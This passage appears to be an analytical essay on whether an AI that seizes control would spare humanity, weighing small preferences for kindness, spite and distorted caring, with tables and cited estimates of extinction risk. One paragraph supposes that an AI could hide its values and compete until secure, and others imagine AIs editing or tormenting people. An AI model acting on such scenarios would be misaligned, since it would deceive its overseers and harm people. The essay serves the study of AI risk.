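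In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI is reasonably likely to have such a preference. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and he thinks they would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on respecting the preferences of weaker agents. An AI may also have a messy mix of motives, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Natural selection and training exert almost no pressure against kindness that takes so few resources. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward them for treating people well.

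Yudkowsky believes human kindness depended on a string of accidents. For example, our ancestors traded favors, used empathy to predict one another, and couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom. Christiano replies that if many separate causes each made humans a little kinder, kindness should be fairly common, since other minds will have causes of their own. This seems right if the causes add up, but not if kindness required most of them at once.

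Christiano at first found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. More training could remove kindness that a less capable AI would have kept. He thinks this matters only if kindness lowers the AI's score in training.

Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 percent chance that an AI that takes over will have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that this motivation will both exist and be enough. But much of this comes from trade, for example with aliens who want humans preserved, and an AI could make such trades without putting any weight on people. Including deaths in the takeover itself, he estimates that half of all people would die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. One of his readers gives only a 1 percent chance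 that training would leave an AI with enough concern for people. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. All of these figures are guesses, and the difference between them has little to do with how many resources it would take to keep people alive.

### What would the AI buy?

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences "in precisely the right way", those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts the AI would do it that way. "Caring about people" could describe many different utility functions, and a maximizer looks for the way to satisfy its own that uses the fewest resources.

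Greenblatt ranks three ways an AI could keep people alive by the resources they require. Preserving Earth takes the most, keeping people's bodies alive in shelters takes less, and scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, called uploads, may take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Storing the scans without ever running them would take even less. Which option the AI chooses therefore depends on which outcomes would satisfy the minor value.

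| The minor value is fully satisfied if | A cheap way to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Records of human minds exist | Scan everyone and store the scans |
| Human minds are active | Run the scans on a small computer |
| Human bodies are alive | Keep people in shelters |
| People approve of their lives | Alter people until they approve |
| People live as they would choose to | Find out what they would choose and provide it |

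Only the last of these would satisfy most people, but it needn't take much more of the AI's resources. Soares mentioned an outcome, which he thought unlikely, in which humanity survives but stays confined to the Solar System with little technology. Shulman answered that an AI could avoid both restrictions with little sacrifice. Suppose bare survival in shelters scores 0.5 on the minor value, and a comfortable civilization with its own star scores 1. For an AI with a billion galaxies, one more star is 10⁻²⁰ of its resources, so any weight above 2 × 10⁻²⁰ is enough to justify the improvement. An AI that has already accepted a month's delay to keep people alive would readily give up the star too.

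*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) similarly concludes that even a slight endorsement of human welfare could leave humanity with no control over the wider universe but no limit on the quality of life that its small share of resources could support. So if an AI keeps people alive but miserable, the reason is probably that its concern for people doesn't include their happiness, or that something else it wants conflicts with their happiness, rather than that making them happy would take too many resources.

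### Distorted caring

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways in which an AI's concern for people could go wrong:

- It grants every wish within a small energy budget, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's wishes for revenge as readily as their wishes for love.
- It holds people forever to the moral standards of the 2020s.
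- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.

They also expect an AI's other preferences to distort its concern for people. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still change them in some ways, just as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

The major value is unlikely to cause these edits if it depends only on resources. Suppose the minor value has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ and loses a tenth of its utility if the AI edits people. For an AI with a billion galaxies, the edits would have to gain the major value a billion stars' worth of resources. Other small preferences about people are more dangerous. Suppose the AI also has a preference for people to be calm, with the same weight of 10⁻¹⁰, and editing them would raise that preference's utility from 0.5 to 0.8. The AI would then edit them,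 because this gain is larger than the minor value's loss. Both preferences are about the same people, so the abundance of stars elsewhere doesn't help.

Soares makes a similar point about fish. He might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. We might spend the $5 on the fish either way, but in the second case we would be choosing their future for them. Soares therefore doubts that even humans have the kind of concern that Christiano attributes to them.

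Christiano replied that people who try to help others usually consult them. If the others dislike the offer, a kind person tries something else, without needing a complete theory of what is good for them. He compared the situation to a weaker species wondering whether humans would kill it. Humans with a slight wish to be nice, and no reason to kill, would probably let it live in its own way. Another participant added that someone afraid of harming aliens by helping them can always leave them alone.

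Soares was more worried about creatures that agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. It is also unclear what consulting a baby would involve, or whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let it grow up. But Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat toward thinking that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

Christiano's reply seems strong against cruder failures, such as uploading people against their will. An AI that loses utility whenever people refuse its help has a reason not to do this, and respecting the refusal takes few resources. The reply is weaker against manipulation, because an AI that influences what people want can get their consent to almost anything.

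In a podcast interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that cared about people a very tiny amount would spare them, but called getting that amount "basically the same problem as 100% caring". He compared it to writing a computer system that is usually DOS and occasionally Windows 11, which requires writing all of Windows 11. He is right that a small weight doesn't help, since multiplying a utility function by a trillionth doesn't make it any easier to specify. But the function itself may be simpler if the AI only has to put a tiny weight on people than if it has to run everything for their benefit. An AI that reliably left people a star and didn't interfere with them wouldn't need to know most of what makes their lives good, because they would work that out themselves.

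### Would the concern survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that an AI would still care about existing people after thinking hard about what caring means. An AI that began with something like human kindness might decide to extend it to every mind that could exist, without favoring those that already do. It might also prefer to be kind to an idealized version of a human. He compared this to someone from an earlier age asking how future people would treat the gods of the sky. We disregard those gods because we no longer think the idea describes anything, not because we decided to be cruel to them.

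In the model, this kind of reflection changes V but may leave w unchanged. The AI could then devote as many resources to kindness as before, with none going to anyone now alive.

Christiano didn't believe humans would abandon 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it would now find horrifying. Habryka answered that the result could horrify us without horrifying the AI at any stage, because we start from different assumptions and would reflect differently.

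Greenblatt distinguishes between caring about how matter ends up and caring about how one treats those one meets. An agent with only the first motive has no reason to favor the people who happen to be using some of that matter now. Humans seem to have both motives, but only the second would reliably protect existing people. Nobody knows whether an AI would keep the second motive, but Habryka's argument doesn't show that it would lose it. He is unsure where his own reflection would lead, which is a reason to expect different minds to reach different conclusions, some of them favorable to people.

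Competition could also remove a small concern for people before the AI has time to reflect on it. If AIs keep building successors, those that use no resources on people may grow slightly faster. A patient AI could hide its values, compete as hard as possible, and act on its values once it is secure. That works for most values, but people won't survive until then if the competition makes Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to shelter them early or at least scan them.

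### Small preferences for harm

Dai asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its motivation to protecting weak agents couldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering, or to having arbitrary power over others. He said that, from a purely selfish perspective, he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on the sum of such desires.

The arithmetic supports his concern. Let V be 1 if people live well, 0 if they die and −1 if they live in torment. If the kind preference has utility V and the spiteful one has utility −V, only the difference between their weights matters.

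| Weight on kindness | Weight on spite | What an AI does if sparing people costs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Keeps people alive and well |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Lets people die |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Keeps people alive in torment |

Tiny concern is effective because acting on it takes so few resources, and tiny spite is effective for the same reason. If the month took a thousandth of the AI's resources instead, people would die in all three cases.

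Christiano replied that he was only arguing against the idea that an AI would be too indifferent to spare people. He also thinks that training creates much weaker pressure toward spite than evolution did, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training. Dai suggested that spite might still arise from training AIs in competition with one another or from trying to give them a sense of justice. Christiano's reply makes spite seem less likely than kindness in AIs that developers train to be helpful. But with weights this small, either preference could be a side effect of something else, even if it isn't useful in training. Greenblatt estimates that active motives to kill people, or do something equally bad to them, add about an 8 percent chance of mass death and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

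### A low weight on everything or no weight on something

So far we have assumed that the value with a small weight covers everything people need. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a partly successful attempt to give an AI human values might not produce this. The AI might instead have most human values at full strength and lack one entirely. In their example, an AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect developers to get that close to human values, but the example shows how lacking a value differs from giving it a small weight.

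Suppose a good life has ten ingredients and needs at least 10 units of each. An AI has a million units and gives human values a total weight of 0.001. If its utility is logarithmic in each ingredient and in its major value, people get 1,000 units, or 100 of each ingredient, which is enough for a good life. A second AI with the same resources cares only about people but omits novelty. It gives them about 111,111 units of each of the other nine ingredients, yet fails to provide a good life. But if the first AI's major value were linear, at one point per unit, people would get only about a thousandth of a unit in total, and the low weight would be no better for them than the missing value.

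Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a robot whose objective mentions only some of the attributes a person cares about. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum. They prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective mentions.

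They also prove a stronger result. If no gain in some attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in others, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing the incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off than any level we choose. Their remedies include letting the person revise the objective as the robot works, which would not help once an AI had taken control. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the model with work on limiting how strongly a system optimizes, a remedy that also depends on someone other than the AI being in control.

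Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can be negative, the best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. An algorithm that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

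If we change the example to give diversity and well-being a weight of 0.01 each, compared with 1 for the other two, the algorithm produces about 0.07 of each. It produces some of both because the first small amount of either uses almost none of the limit. If the four amounts themselves had to add up to at most 20, the algorithm would produce no diversity or well-being.
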